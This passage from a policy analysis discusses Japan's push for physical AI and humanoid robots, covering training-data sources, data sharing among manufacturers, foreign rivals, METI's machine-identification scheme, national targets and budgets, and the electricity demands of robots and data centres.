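| Machine-tool logs | Predicting faults and planning production | Images and body movements |
| Movements of fixed robot arms | Similar gripping and assembly tasks | Walking, balance and a conversion to its own joints |
| Video of workers | The order of steps and the shape of each movement | The forces involved and a conversion to its own joints |
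| A person guiding a humanoid remotely | Nearly every part of the task | More examples, including of things going wrong |

Factories have a lot of the first kind of data and almost none of the last. Companies will have to create most of the useful data, so Japan's advantage lies more in its workplaces and skilled workers than in its archives.

The archives are also inconsistent. In a machine-tool study for METI, *我が国工作機械産業の競争力強化に関するルール形成戦略に係る調査*, Arthur D. Little (2025) found that companies could not easily link their data because they differed too much in their use of 3D design software, the information they passed on, data quality and file formats. European carmakers had gone further towards common practice, largely because they pushed their suppliers to adopt it. According to METI's manufacturing white paper, a lack of staff, money and information holds back digital work at many Japanese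 firms, particularly small businesses. Firms without computer staff are unlikely to prepare clean datasets for a robot startup.

#### Willingness to share

A manufacturer has good reasons to keep its records private. If a parts supplier discloses that a component takes four minutes to machine instead of six, its biggest customer may ask for a lower price. Video of a production line can reveal a method that took years to develop.

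Companies do share data when the purpose is narrow and the benefit is obvious. DMG Mori, the machine-tool maker in the Japanese government's scheme, already takes part in Catena-X, a European data network for the car industry. ブルーメンシュテンゲル, in *DMG森精機データ共有ユースケース*, describes a project in which carmakers and suppliers exchange information about demand and production capacity. Volkswagen alone needed 1,000 employees to manage its purchasing risks, so both carmakers and suppliers could expect to save work. But a supplier reveals much less by reporting its spare capacity than by handing over film of its best technicians.

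The drug maker Tsumura and four other companies began full operations at a joint data collection centre on 26 August 2026, according to News On Japan's *Five Japanese Companies Launch Physical AI Data Collection Center*. If robots practise there on tasks that all five companies need, no partner has to open its own factory to the others. But a practice area lacks the clutter and odd faults of a real production line.

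#### Transfer between robots

Evidence is mixed on whether one robot's data help another. Zheng and colleagues' cart-pushing robot did much worse without data from other robots of the same model, but Hu and colleagues had more success transferring training from other kinds of robot.

General skills, such as recognising a handle and reaching for it, probably transfer better between robots than exact forces and joint movements. Donut Robotics plans to redesign its robot in 2027, and recordings made on cinnamon 2 may lose some of their value when the arms, hands or cameras change. The company could limit the loss by recording the positions of the hand and the object as well as the joint angles, because a new arm can still aim for the same position.

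#### Rivals' own data

Other countries can do the same. China's data collection centres already use large numbers of humanoids to make the kind of recording in the last row of the table, and China has more factories than Japan in which to try the results. In Europe, Siemens and several machine-tool makers, including Trumpf, Heller and Grob, agreed to pool anonymised machine data for industrial AI. Siemens' *Machine manufacturers join forces* (2025) announced the alliance almost a year before the Japanese scheme made the news.

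American companies can also gain access through partnerships. Imai is right that a model developer can't download a factory's records, but NVIDIA now works directly with Fanuc and Yaskawa. Although such deals may leave the data under Japanese control, they weaken the idea that only Japanese AI companies can have close relations with Japanese industry.

New demonstrations don't take much labor to record, either. Zheng and colleagues used 200 per task. At two minutes each, including putting everything back, an operator would need about seven hours per task. Five hundred tasks would take some 3,300 hours, less than two years' work for one person. A well-funded rival with a room full of robots could do that in a few weeks, provided it had people who knew how to do the tasks.

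Japan's argument is strongest for data that foreign rivals can't easily collect. A rival can hire operators to fold boxes anywhere, but it would struggle to reproduce the judgement of an experienced finisher who feels when a surface is smooth enough. Nursing-home routines and Japanese construction methods are similarly hard to study from abroad. Local data should therefore help Donut Robotics serve Japanese customers, including those who won't let video leave the country, but it is less likely to make the company's robot competitive in an American warehouse.

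A Japanese supplier may also understand a site's safety rules, inspectors and working habits better than a foreign one, and can send an engineer the same day. But foreign companies can also hire Japanese engineers, and international standards will make some of this knowledge available to everyone. Donut Robotics would also have to prove its own safety record, since it can't rely on Fanuc's.

### The machine-data scheme

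Japan's government is trying to solve part of the data problem by giving factory machines common identification numbers. Each company can currently label its machines and records in its own way, which makes the records hard to combine. The plan involves major manufacturers, including DMG Mori and the construction-machinery maker Komatsu.

Suppose one company mills a metal part and another finds a crack in it two weeks later. If both companies identify the part by the same number, software can trace it to a particular milling machine and look for unusual vibration on the day it was milled. With data from thousands of parts, a model could learn which vibrations lead to cracks.

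ABeam Consulting (2025), which studied such numbers for METI, examined their use in monitoring machining processes, planning production across a factory and analysing losses. None of these uses involves a humanoid. Ono hopes that common standards will eventually help humanoids coordinate with smaller robots and machines. This is reasonable, because a humanoid that loads parts would benefit from knowing which machine it is standing at and whether that machine has finished, although it would still have to learn how to pick up the part.

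The number is also the easy part of the scheme. Companies would still need to use the same file format and have a reason to share their records, which are the obstacles Arthur D. Little identified. The scheme's value will therefore depend on the agreements that come with it.

A smaller public project comes closer to what humanoids need. NEDO, the government's agency for industrial research, is backing the AI Robot Association (AIRoA) to place robots in at least 35 homes. NEDO's *実家庭におけるロボット動作データの自律的拡大に向けたデータエコシステムの研究開発* explains that people will control the robots remotely at first, and a VLA will take over more of the work as the data accumulate. AIRoA plans to release data in a format compatible with LeRobot, an open collection of robot-learning software. That makes the recordings equally useful to small Japanese startups and their foreign competitors.

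### National targets and budgets

Japan wants its AI robot industry to reach ¥20 trillion (about $127 billion) by 2040, with more than 30% of the world market (Cailian Press, 2026, *日本将利用工业机械收集物理人工智能数据*). If Japan met both targets exactly, the world market would be worth about ¥67 trillion. The whole humanoid industry took in $740 million in the first half of 2026. Japan's target for one year is about 86 times the industry's annual revenue at that rate.

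The comparison is slightly unfair because the target covers much more than humanoids. METI's *AX（AI Transformation）の概念図*, a diagram the economy minister presented to the government's growth strategy council, shows data from homes, hospitals, farms, roads, building sites and factories feeding into AI for driverless vehicles, surgical robots, cooking machines and care robots. Japan could come close to its target with factory arms and autonomous construction machinery while selling very few humanoids.

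METI's fiscal 2026 budget includes about ¥387 billion for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and physical AI, so only part of it will go to robotics. The full amount would buy more than 20,000 humanoids at cinnamon 1's price, about half the number shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. The money will probably do more good if spent on shared data, testing sites and early orders than on another humanoid body, since Chinese companies already sell adequate ones cheaply.

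### Electricity supply

The experts on the July programme named three conditions for Japanese leadership: lower costs, rare earths and power supply. They thought advanced robots would need more electricity to operate, but the robots' own power use is a minor problem.

Assume that a full-size humanoid uses an average of 500 watts, works 16 hours a day and loses 10% of its electricity in charging:

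daily use = 0.5 kW × 16 hours ÷ 0.9 = 8.9 kWh

A cinnamon 1 robot would use about 3,200 kWh a year. At ¥25 per kWh, the electricity would cost around ¥81,000, or roughly 2% of the robot's annual cost if its price is spread over five years. A million such robots would use 3.2 billion kWh a year, about a third of one percent of the roughly 985 billion kWh Japan generated in fiscal 2023.

Data centres are a better reason for concern. One that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses as much electricity as 270,000 of these robots. Japan imports most of its fuel, and new data centres can wait years for a grid connection. In its energy plan, the government expects annual generation to rise to between 1,100 and 1,200 billion kWh by 2040, partly because of data centres and chip factories. China and the United States both have much larger power systems.

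How much this matters for robots depends on which models Japanese companies build. At one kilowatt per processor, including cooling, SONIC's week of training on 128 processors would have taken roughly 21,500 kWh, about what seven humanoids would use in a year. Japanese companies could therefore easily train a walking controller. Training a leading general-purpose model takes far more electricity, but Ono's plan to adapt existing models would avoid most of that.

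Running the models could use a lot of energy if the robots rely on remote computers. A robot that kept a one-kilowatt processor busy for its 16-hour day would use 16 kWh in the data centre, nearly twice the energy it used for movement. If ten robots shared the processor, each one's share would fall to 1.6 kWh. Developers can also reduce data-centre use by running smaller models on the robot, which avoids the connection delay.

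On a building site, the more immediate difficulty is keeping the robot charged. A humanoid with a battery life of about three hours would need five recharges or battery swaps to cover those 16 hours. Somebody has to provide a dry charging point on an unfinished building and swap the batteries, unless the robot can do both itself.
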